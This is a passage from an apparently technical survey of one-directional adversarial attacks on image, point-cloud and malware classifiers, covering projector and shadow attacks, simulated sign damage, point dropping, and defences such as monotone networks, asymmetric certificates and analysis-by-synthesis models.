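A stricter rule could multiply each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, as a remove-only mask does to each MNIST pixel. No pattern could then get stronger or change sign. Using one transform for the whole image would also avoid the block edges. Amerehi and Healy's attack already multiplies the strength of each frequency across the whole image, so capping those multipliers at 1 would give a remove-only version. Weakening the high frequencies would still leave faint ripples beside sharp edges.

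## When does the physical world allow only one direction?

A program that edits a stored image can raise or lower any pixel value, so in the experiments described so far, researchers chose to allow only one direction. Someone who changes the scene in front of a camera may not have that choice. A lamp can only add light to a wall, and a scraper can only remove paint.

### Light that can only be added

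*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used a projector to alter what a camera sees without touching the camera or the scene. A projector pointed straight at the camera would have to stand in front of the object it was altering, so the attack relied on lens flare. When a strong light shines into a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass elements and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a faint patch, called a ghost. The ghost can fall on the image of a traffic sign while the projector stands to one side, and it can carry a coarse pattern.

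The ghost's light adds to the light from the sign, so if x is the ordinary image and Δ is the added pattern, Δ must be zero or more at every pixel and in every colour channel. In terms of light, the attack can only add, whatever the projector's settings.

The search for a pattern minimises its size plus a term that falls as the target class's score overtakes the others. Man and colleagues could have clipped negative values to zero after each step. Instead, they replaced the usual measure of size with a "biased penalty" that rises faster on the negative side:

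R(Δ) = e^(−α(Δ + ω)) + e^(β(Δ + ω)) − η

The constants ω and η place the penalty's lowest point at Δ = 0 and make it zero there. (The printed formula subtracts ω, which would move the lowest point to about 0.28.) With the paper's settings of α = 8 and β = 2, the penalty is 16.8 at −0.5 but only 1.9 at +0.5. The difference is much smaller near zero, where the penalty is 0.17 at −0.1 and 0.11 at +0.1. The search can therefore end at slightly negative values, which the projector can only show as black.

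Man and colleagues don't explain why they avoided a hard limit, but a smooth penalty suits their search. Clipping can disrupt the momentum used by their optimiser, Adam. They also model the projected light as noisy, with simulated pixels scattered around an average value that the attacker sets for each block of the pattern. Even a block with an average of exactly zero would therefore have negative values at half its pixels.

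The attacker can't remove the original sign, which remains evidence against the new label. In simulation, the attack always succeeded in creating a traffic sign against a dark background, and it succeeded 75% of the time in turning one sign into another with an 8 by 8 pattern. The patterns for creating signs looked somewhat like the real signs, and those for MNIST looked roughly like digits, as did JSMA's additions to a blank image. The patterns for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs looked random.

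Sunlight also limits an attacker who can only add light. In outdoor tests, the attack failed completely at noon. It produced the chosen label 51% of the time at dusk and 42.9% at night.

### Why added light can still darken an image

Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so extra light in one place can make everything else darker. Man and colleagues model the final value of a pixel as

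y = γ · (g + x), with γ = E / (E + I)

Here x is the pixel's ordinary value, g is the ghost's contribution, E is the strength of the surrounding light and I is the strength of the projector's light at the camera. If E and I are equal, γ is one half. A pixel at 0.8 outside the ghost then falls to 0.4, and a pixel inside the ghost gets brighter only if g is larger than x.

The attack therefore adds light to the scene but makes some pixels in the image brighter and others darker, which would lie outside the add-only set. The attacker still has far less freedom than a two-sided attacker, since the darkening is the same everywhere and so can't erase one chosen stroke. The attack also works without the darkening. On a second camera, where Man and colleagues could not switch on automatic exposure, it still created the chosen sign 75% of the time at the shortest distance.

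### Starting from grey light

A projector that is already on can also remove light, by dimming. Suppose a spot on a wall has a brightness of 0.3 under the room's own light and 0.7 when a projector shines on it at full strength, and that brightness rises in proportion to the projector's setting. What an attacker can do to that spot depends on the setting that counts as the original:

| Projector at the start | Starting brightness | Can rise by | Can fall by |
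|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full white | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |

In all three cases the attacker can produce the same range of final brightness, from 0.3 to 0.7. The cases differ only in their baseline, which determines whether the attack is add-only, two-sided or remove-only. The grey baseline also halves the largest possible change, so the same final image can count as a smaller edit.

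Recent projector studies use the grey baseline. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) both start the search from a plain grey pattern and measure the change from the scene under that grey light. *SPAA* (2020) had already defined its attack relative to a "null" projector image, and *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) had started from uniform illumination.

Han and colleagues tested their patterns on five real scenes, each from 20 camera positions not used in the search. Three classifiers gave a wrong label 74.9% of the time, compared with 56.9% for Li and colleagues' method. When the attack had to produce one chosen label, the success rates were 32.0% and 18.8%. The average colour difference from the grey-lit scene was about 1.6 on a scale designed to match human vision. The difference from the same scene with the projector off would have been larger,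 because it would include the grey light.

The fair baseline depends on how the scene was lit before the attack. Han and colleagues consider rooms where projectors already display content on real objects, so a projector-lit scene is a reasonable baseline. If an attacker brings a projector into an ordinary room, the grey light is part of the attack, and the attacker has only added light. Dimming the projector cannot remove the room's own light in either case.

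An attacker can remove some of that light by casting a shadow. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier shadow attack with an earlier laser attack on eight traffic-sign classifiers, using two datasets. Shadows fooled the classifiers 81.4% of the time on the first dataset and 73.5% on the second, compared with 70.1% and 59.7% for lasers. Shadows did better in 13 of the 16 combinations of classifier and dataset. Both attacks altered roughly 27% of the image, but they differed in shape and were not matched in strength, so this is only weak evidence that removing light works better than adding it.

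### Fading, peeling and dirt

The main subject of Irshad and colleagues is damage that looks like ordinary wear. Some kinds of wear delete a sign's markings and others add marks, and this doesn't line up with brightening and darkening. On a white speed-limit sign with black digits, for example:

| Damage | Effect on the markings | Usual effect on pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | weakens the digits | raises them |
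| Peeling paint | removes pieces of the digits | depends on the material underneath |
| Dirt or rust on the white area | adds marks | lowers them |
| Dirt over a digit | hides part of the digit | raises them if the dirt is lighter than the paint |
| A dark crack across the white area | adds a thin line | lowers them |

Dirt can add or remove image content, depending on where it lands. Peeling paint can do both at once, because a missing flake removes content and may add a visible edge.

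Irshad and colleagues define natural damage by its cause, such as sunlight, rain or dust, rather than by its direction. They collected 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, and trained an image generator to turn a clean sign into a damaged one. A list of numbers, the "damage style code", controls how the damage looks. The attack starts with a random code and tries 30 variations of it. If none fools the classifier, the attack keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and searches more widely around it, for up to 15 rounds.

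On average, this fooled the classifiers 91.4% of the time on one set of signs and 93.3% on the other. Unoptimised damage is much less harmful. A classifier trained without any damaged examples still read 90.1% of real damaged signs correctly. MNIST has a similar gap between random flips and flips chosen by an attack.

The generated damage looked fairly realistic. In a survey of 32 people, it scored 3.66 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.17 for real signs, 2.17 for the laser attack and 1.66 for the shadow attack.

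None of this shows how well an attacker could do by only deleting markings, because one style code can combine fading with dirt and cracks. The physical test doesn't show it either, because Irshad and colleagues photographed printed pictures of damaged signs, and a printer can put ink anywhere. A person scraping a real sign could not add the dirt, and natural weathering isn't optimized to fool a classifier. Testing deletion by itself would require a generator trained only on faded and peeling signs, or a rule that stops the generator from adding marks to blank areas.

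### Adding and dropping points in 3D

A point cloud describes the surface of an object as a list of points, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, which self-driving cars and robots use to recognise objects. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) treats adding, dropping and shifting points as separate types of attack, as does *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025).

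Adding and removing are easier to tell apart in a point cloud than in a photograph, because a point is either in the cloud or not, while a photograph requires someone to decide which colour counts as empty. The experiments below edit stored point clouds, so they measure how much damage each kind of change can do but don't show which kind an attacker could carry out on a real scanner.

Gradient attacks work well for adding points because the network's scores change smoothly with a point's coordinates. The attack can place a new point close to an existing one and then use the gradient to move it. Dropping a point is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient to follow. The attack could instead test every combination of points to drop, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of points.

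Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, got around this by treating a dropped point as one that has moved to the centre of the object. They reason that the outer points give an object its shape, and that a point at the centre, which would be in the same place for every object, gives almost no information about which object it is. The approach also fits how PointNet, an early point-cloud network, works. PointNet computes a set of features for each point and keeps only the largest value of each feature, so a point that never has the largest value has no effect on the result.

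To check the substitution, Zheng and colleagues made thousands of pairs of point clouds. They dropped 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of the pairs.

Moving a point inwards does have a slope. Let r_i be the distance of point i from the centre, and L the network's loss, which rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The score for dropping the point is

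s_i = −(∂L/∂r_i) · r_i²

If the loss rises as the point moves inwards, the score is positive and the point helps the network. Multiplying the slope by r_i once would estimate the effect of moving the point all the way to the centre, and points farther out have farther to move. The second factor of r_i gives extra weight to the outermost points. With a slope of −0.2, a point at distance 1 scores 0.2, and a point at distance 0.5 scores 0.05.

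The attack drops the five points with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the remaining points and repeats. (The paper's printed algorithm swaps the highest and lowest scores, but its text describes the version given here.) Zheng and colleagues used the attack to drop 200 points from each shape in two collections, 3D-MNIST, which has point clouds made from MNIST digits, and ModelNet40, which has computer models of 40 kinds of object.

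| Accuracy after dropping 200 of 1,024 points | 3D-MNIST, random | 3D-MNIST, highest scores | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | about 95% | 49.2% | about 88% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 95–96% | 59.5% | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 96–97% | 76.4% | 89–91% | 64.2% |

The dropped points tended to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp, and people also misidentified several of the altered objects. Some of the network's errors may therefore be reasonable given the points that remain. When Zheng and colleagues instead removed the lowest-scoring points, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 rose to 91.4%.

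### Which is stronger on the same classifiers?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, tested both directions on eight networks. They assumed an attacker who could not see inside these networks, so they used a separate PointNet to alter the ModelNet40 objects and then showed the altered objects to all eight. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives accuracy without any defence.

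| Network | Unaltered | 100 points added | 200 points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| PointNet++ | 89.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| DGCNN | 89.4% | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| PointConv | 88.7% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| PCT | 90.0% | 82.3% | 71.3% |
| CurveNet | 89.5% | 79.9% | 71.3% |
| RPC | 89.4% | 80.8% | 69.9% |
| GDANet | 89.1% | 83.5% | 72.3% |
| Average | 89.1% | 79.9% | 70.7% |

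Dropping points lowered every network's accuracy more than adding them did, but it also changed twice as many points. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.4 percentage points with dropping and 9.2 with adding, so the loss per changed point was the same. The loss may not grow in proportion to the number of changed points, so a fair comparison would need runs that drop and add equal numbers.

Matching the two attacks by distance would be harder. L2 size requires each point to have a counterpart in the other cloud, so Naderi and Bajić recommend measures based on nearest neighbours. One of these, the Chamfer distance, adds up the squared distances from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, and it has to do this in both directions. If a cloud has points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and an attacker drops the last one, every remaining point still has an exact match in the original,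 so the distance from the altered cloud to the original is zero. The distance from the original to the altered cloud is 1, because the dropped point is 1 away from its nearest remaining neighbour. The formula that Ji and colleagues print goes only from the altered cloud to the original, so it gives zero for any deletion.

The order reverses when the attacker can use the gradients of the network under attack, and adding points then does more damage than dropping them. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an undefended network that labelled 71.0% of unaltered ModelNet40 objects correctly. Dropping 200 points lowered this to 53.0%, while two versions of an attack that adds points lowered it to 0.04% and zero. On ScanObjectNN, a collection of scans of real objects, dropping points lowered accuracy only from 52.7% to 49.0%, while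 both adding attacks lowered it to zero.

The MNIST result, that adding beats removing under a cap, therefore also holds on point clouds when the attacker has full access to the network, as JSMA does. It doesn't hold in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, where the attacker had to prepare the changes on a different network. A likely reason is that an adding attack tunes the position of each new point to one network, and those positions may not fool another, while a dropped part is missing for every network. Zheng and colleagues found that point clouds with points dropped to fool PointNet also caused many errors in PointNet++ and DGCNN.

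## Can a defence exploit knowing the direction of the attack?

A defender who knows that attackers can only add ink can choose a classifier with a monotone score, meaning one that never falls when a pixel value rises. Suppose a detector labels an image "8" when its score s(x) is above zero. If the score is monotone, the detector may still miss some 8s, but no add-only attack can make it miss an 8 that it would otherwise have caught.

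A monotone score also makes removal easy to test. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the remove-only attacker's best image is

x′_i = max(0, x_i − ε) for every pixel i

Every other image the attacker may produce has at least as much ink at every pixel, so its score can't be lower. If the detector still classifies this image as an "8", no removal of size ε can fool it, and neither can a two-sided change of size ε, because additions only raise the score. Repeating this test ten times, halving the range of possible ε each time, gives the certified radius to within about 0.001.

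This shortcut doesn't work under an L0 limit. An attacker who can erase ten pixels can choose from many sets of ten, and no single result has the least ink at every pixel, so the defender has to search for the worst result.

### What a monotone network costs

A network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Fleshman and colleagues trained such networks by setting negative weights to zero after every step.

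Setting the three negative weights of the earlier six-pixel classifier to zero raises the example's margin from 0.8 to 1. Adding ink can no longer lower the margin, and a remove-only attacker now needs an ε of 0.91 instead of 0.73. But ink at pixels 4 and 6 used to be evidence for the rival class, and it no longer affects the margin. An image with ink at pixels 1, 2, 4 and 6 had a margin of −0.3 and correctly got the rival's label. Its margin is now 1, so it gets the wrong label without any attack.

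The same trade-off appears in spam filters and malware detectors. Fleshman and colleagues found that adding seven words to each message got all the spam past an ordinary filter trained on a 2006 collection. When the filter was restricted to non-negative weights, added words had no effect, but accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6%. For a network that reads the raw bytes of program files, the same constraint cut the attack's success rate from 95.4% to 0.6% but lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%.

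The remaining 0.6% got through because the attack didn't only add content to the network's input. The network pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, and it had learned to treat this padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending bytes replaced some of the padding, which removed a little of that evidence. A monotone score protects only against changes that are still additions when they reach the network's input.

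Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this defence on Android malware and measured performance with F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. An ordinary network had an F1 of 37.5%. Constraining only its output layer lowered F1 to 17.5% and didn't stop the strongest attack, because added features could still lower the values that reached that layer. Constraining every layer stopped all the attacks but lowered F1 to 13.1%.

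The paper's own design, MalSets, avoids most of this loss. It processes each feature of an app separately, keeps the largest value in each of 200 channels, and combines those values using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so the part that processes the features needs no constraint. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, and none of the five attacks got past it. The same design without the constraint to non-negative weights had an F1 of 48.1%, but the strongest attack got past it 96.5% of the time.

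PointNet also keeps the largest value of each feature, so a detector for one kind of object could use the same construction to resist added points. Herzog and colleagues tested only Android apps.

A defender who needs complete protection against additions needs a monotone detector. If no addition can change a detector's answer from "8" to "not 8", then the answer, written as 1 for "8" and 0 for "not 8", never falls when ink is added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves more generally that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotone one. The practical question is how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried softer constraints to recover accuracy, but a network that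 keeps some negative weights is no longer guaranteed to resist every addition.

### Why it can't protect every digit

A classifier that chooses between two digits, a and b, can't have monotone protection for both. Its margin for a over b is m_ab = z_a − z_b, and its margin for b over a is m_ba = −m_ab. If adding ink never lowers m_ab, it never raises m_ba, so both margins can be non-decreasing only if neither changes when ink is added. Every image is a blank page with ink added, so both margins would be the same for all images, and the classifier would always choose the same digit.

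An 8 contains a 3, so a monotone detector that accepts the 3 must also accept the 8. A monotone score can stop an attacker from hiding an 8 by drawing on it, but not from turning a 3 into an 8.

Partial protection is possible with ten classes. A designer could rank the digits and ensure that the margin of each higher-ranked digit over each lower-ranked one never shrinks as ink is added. Adding ink could then only move the label up the ranking, and erasing could only move it down. Of the 90 ordered pairs of original and target digits, 45 would be protected against adding ink and the other 45 against erasing. On a seven-segment display, this works if each digit ranks above all the digits it contains, with 8 at the top and possibly 1 at the bottom. A 1 at the bottom would have no protection against added ink, and an 8 would have none against erasing. Handwritten digits may fit such a ranking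 much less well.

Making the weights non-negative doesn't by itself create these monotone margins. For each input to the last layer, a designer can add the same large enough positive number to all ten classes' weights to make them all non-negative. All ten scores then rise by the same amount, so the margins and the network's vulnerability don't change.

Fleshman and colleagues therefore trained their image networks as separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each class, and constrained only the final layers. Their MNIST network was 98.6% accurate, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary one. A moderately strong gradient attack couldn't make it give a chosen wrong label with at least 30% confidence. This was probably because the detector for the original digit still responded strongly, which limited the new digit's share of the total. But the network had no advantage when the attacker would accept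 any wrong label, and projected gradient descent defeated it even for chosen labels.

### Certificates with different limits up and down

A certificate can treat the two directions differently without changing the network. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, illustrates this with a classifier that takes a single number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The input 0.3 is 0.2 below the boundary, so a symmetric certificate guarantees the label from 0.1 to 0.5. But lowering the input can't change the label, so a certificate with separate limits for increases and decreases covers everything from 0 to 0.5. A remove-only attack on this input therefore can't succeed, and an add-only attack must raise it by more than 0.2.

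Their method, Amoeba, gives every pixel a lower and an upper limit. These limits form a box, and Amoeba looks for the box with the largest volume in which the label is guaranteed not to change. It checks a box by passing ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a unit has weights of 0.6 on a pixel between 0.7 and 1 and −0.9 on a pixel between 0 and 0.2, its lowest possible value is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The box is safe if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. This test can reject a safe box, because a single image may not be able to produce all the extreme values at once.

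On one Fashion-MNIST network, the average certified range per pixel was 1.41 times as wide as with one symmetric limit for all pixels, and 1.33 times as wide as with a separate symmetric limit for each pixel. The calculation took 1.53 seconds on average, compared with 1.23 seconds for the single limit and 1.43 seconds for the separate limits. Li and colleagues point out that with 784 pixels the volume grows by a factor of 1.41 to the power of 784. However, the gain per pixel is a better guide to how much harder an attack becomes. The optimisation problem as printed doesn't keep the limits within the valid pixel range, so part of the gain could come from images that can't exist.

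Amoeba allows changes in both directions at once, so it doesn't fully use the knowledge that an attacker can move in only one. In the original six-pixel example, a box with a downward limit of ε₁ and an upward limit of ε₂ is safe if 1.1ε₁ + 1.3ε₂ is less than 0.8. If the two limits are equal, each can be almost 0.33. If the defender knows that the attacker only adds, ε₁ can be zero and ε₂ can be almost 0.62.

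The certificates can also help an attacker. Li and colleagues restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack to the pixels with the narrowest certified ranges. On an MNIST network, the restricted attack still succeeded every time. It changed 57 pixels on average instead of 415, and the average sum of its absolute changes fell from 28.8 to 19.5, but its L2 size rose from 2.22 to 3.04.

### Protecting one class in both directions

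The feature-convex networks of Pfrommer and colleagues protect one chosen class against both adding and removing image content. They also use non-negative weights, but only after the first layer, and the input pixels can feed directly into later layers with weights of either sign. The score g is therefore convex (it curves upwards or is flat in every direction), but adding ink can still lower it.

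A convex function never falls below its tangent at any point. The slopes at the original image therefore limit how far any change can lower the score, including a large one. For the simplest version, which Pfrommer and colleagues used on MNIST, the certified radius is

r(x) = g(x) / (size of the gradient of g at x)

The size of the gradient is its largest absolute slope for an L1 limit, its Euclidean length for L2, and the sum of its absolute slopes for L∞. If the score is 2 and the largest absolute slope is 0.25, the L1 radius is 8, so changing fewer than eight whole pixels can't flip the label.

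This formula counts slopes of both signs, but it adapts easily to a one-way rule. An add-only attacker can lower the tangent only at pixels with negative slopes. If the steepest of these is −0.1, the L1 radius against additions is 20. If the slope of 0.25 is positive, the radius against removals is still 8.

In the MNIST test, the network had to distinguish 3s from 8s, with 3 as the protected class. Its L1 radii were similar to or larger than those of competing methods. Its L2 radii were generally slightly smaller than those from randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image. Its L∞ radii were much smaller than those of a specialised network. Calculating a radius took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with more than two seconds for randomised smoothing.

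Pfrommer and colleagues also trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits. The median radius was usually about the same whichever digit of a pair they protected, with exceptions such as 1 and 9. The hardest pairs were 3 and 8, 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. In each of these pairs, one digit contains the other on a seven-segment display. If an attacker could only draw or only erase, the two directions of such a pair would be very different. When an attacker can do both, the distance is the same in either direction, which may explain the similar radii.

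### Rounding to black and white

Tramèr and colleagues tested thresholding, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and so undoes most small changes in both directions. Small changes can still push mid-grey pixels across the threshold, but an attacker who can only add content can use only those below 0.5, and one who can only remove it can use only those above 0.5.

Drawing or erasing whole pixels defeats this defence. A pixel that goes from 1 to 0 is still 0 after rounding.

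Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured both effects using two-sided attacks. Thresholding raised the median L∞ change needed to fool a network from 0.08 to 0.34. The median number of pixels that had to change rose only from 9 to 11, and the median L2 size fell from 1.1 to 0.9. The fall makes sense because raising a blank pixel to 0.5 now has the same effect, after rounding, as filling it in completely, with half the L2 size.

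Schott and colleagues found that the network with thresholding misclassified 36% of the digits under an L∞ limit of 0.3. This is much higher than the 11.4% that Tramèr and colleagues found, but they ran only one attack, on a different network, while Schott and colleagues ran many and kept the best result for each image.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that an attacker can easily get around thresholding. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees before a gradient attack with the same limit of 0.3, accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Flipping five random pixels as well brought accuracy below 50%. Rotation probably helps the attack by creating more grey pixels along the edges of strokes.

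### Comparing an image with digits the model can draw

Schott and colleagues' own defence is an analysis-by-synthesis model with ten generators, each trained on one digit. For each digit, the model searches for the generated image that best matches the input, starting from 8,000 random candidates and improving the best one in 50 gradient steps. It then chooses the digit whose generated image fits best, with a penalty for unusual images.

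A stray speck has little effect on this comparison. If no generator draws ink in the corner, a full-ink speck there adds 1 to the squared difference for all ten digits, so the ranking stays the same. More generally, suppose the best drawing of the current digit has value a at some pixel, and the best drawing of a rival has value b. Changing that pixel by δ shifts the comparison towards the rival by 2δ(b − a), as long as the drawings stay the same. An add-only attacker therefore gains only where the rival has more ink, and a remove-only attacker only where it has less, so either has to make the image look more like the rival.

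The table shows the share of digits that each network still read correctly under the strongest attacks that Schott and colleagues found.

| Network | No attack | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with thresholding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
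| Analysis by synthesis, with thresholding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The two analysis-by-synthesis models did far better than the others when the attacker could change whole pixels. The median attack had to change 22 pixels without thresholding and 36 with it. But the version that did best under the L2 limit did badly under the L∞ limit. A change of 0.3 at every pixel has an L2 size of 8.4, so an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows much larger total changes than an L2 limit of 1.5.

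Schott and colleagues say that successful attacks on their model usually produce images near the point where people would also hesitate between two digits. Their randomly chosen examples support this, and so does the way the model works. If they are right, some of the "errors" in the table are reasonable readings of ambiguous images. The model was also one of the five networks that often made the opposite mistake, keeping the old label after an edit had changed the digit people saw.

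The results may also make the model look more robust than it is. An attacker can't compute the model's exact gradients, so Schott and colleagues had to estimate them or use attacks that don't need them. They also designed an attack for this model, but a better one could exist. The model is also slow and hard to scale, and an early version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate.

### Does protection carry over to the other direction?

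Training a linear classifier against additions probably won't help it against removals. The two attacks use different pixels, so training on images with added ink penalises only the negative weights. It could even make removal attacks easier, if the classifier comes to rely more on the ink that supports the correct label. In a deep network, the same hidden units respond to both kinds of change, so some protection could carry over.

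Neither Schott and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues trained a classifier against one direction and tested it in the other. The closest evidence comes from testing the L∞-trained network against changes to whole pixels. It was the most accurate network in the table under the L∞ limit, but the median attack needed to change only four pixels to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Training against one kind of change can therefore leave a network more vulnerable to another, though this result compares limits rather than directions.

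The malware results show that training against additions can help against further additions. Herzog and colleagues updated their detectors every month with newly labelled apps, including some that had been attacked. For the version of MalSets without the final constraint, the attack's success rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. A simple linear detector trained the same way was still fooled every time. The researchers did not test removal attacks, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

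A simple experiment on MNIST would train one network on add-only attacks and another on remove-only attacks, then test each against both, with the same limits and with blank pixels excluded from the removal search.

### Would checking for a dirty background help?

A defender could also try to detect attacks by looking for ink where there should be none. Every original MNIST digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so ink scattered far outside that area is suspicious.

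This check can't detect a remove-only attack, because removing ink never increases the amount of ink in the background. If the original image passes, every image made by erasing part of it also passes. The same is true of any monotone alarm, meaning one whose score never falls when ink is added. A count of isolated specks isn't monotone, because erasing the pixels around a piece of ink can leave it isolated and raise the count.

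An add-only attacker could also avoid the background check by thickening existing strokes, as SCAR does. Measuring total ink wouldn't catch this reliably. A typical 1 has about 78 ink pixels, and the digit with the most ink has about 195 on average. Adding 32 pixels to a 1 brings it to 110, well within the normal range for digits. Removing 28 from an average digit leaves 122, which is also normal.

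Checking how well an image matches any real digit could detect both added and removed content, because specks and missing pieces both make the match worse. The analysis-by-synthesis model already lowers its confidence when none of the digits it generates fits the image well. Schott and colleagues tried to turn random noise into images that each network would label as a chosen digit with at least 90% confidence. They succeeded with the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one, but not with their own analysis-by-synthesis model. They didn't test whether low confidence also reveals digits with a few added or erased pixels. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for changes that keep the match close.
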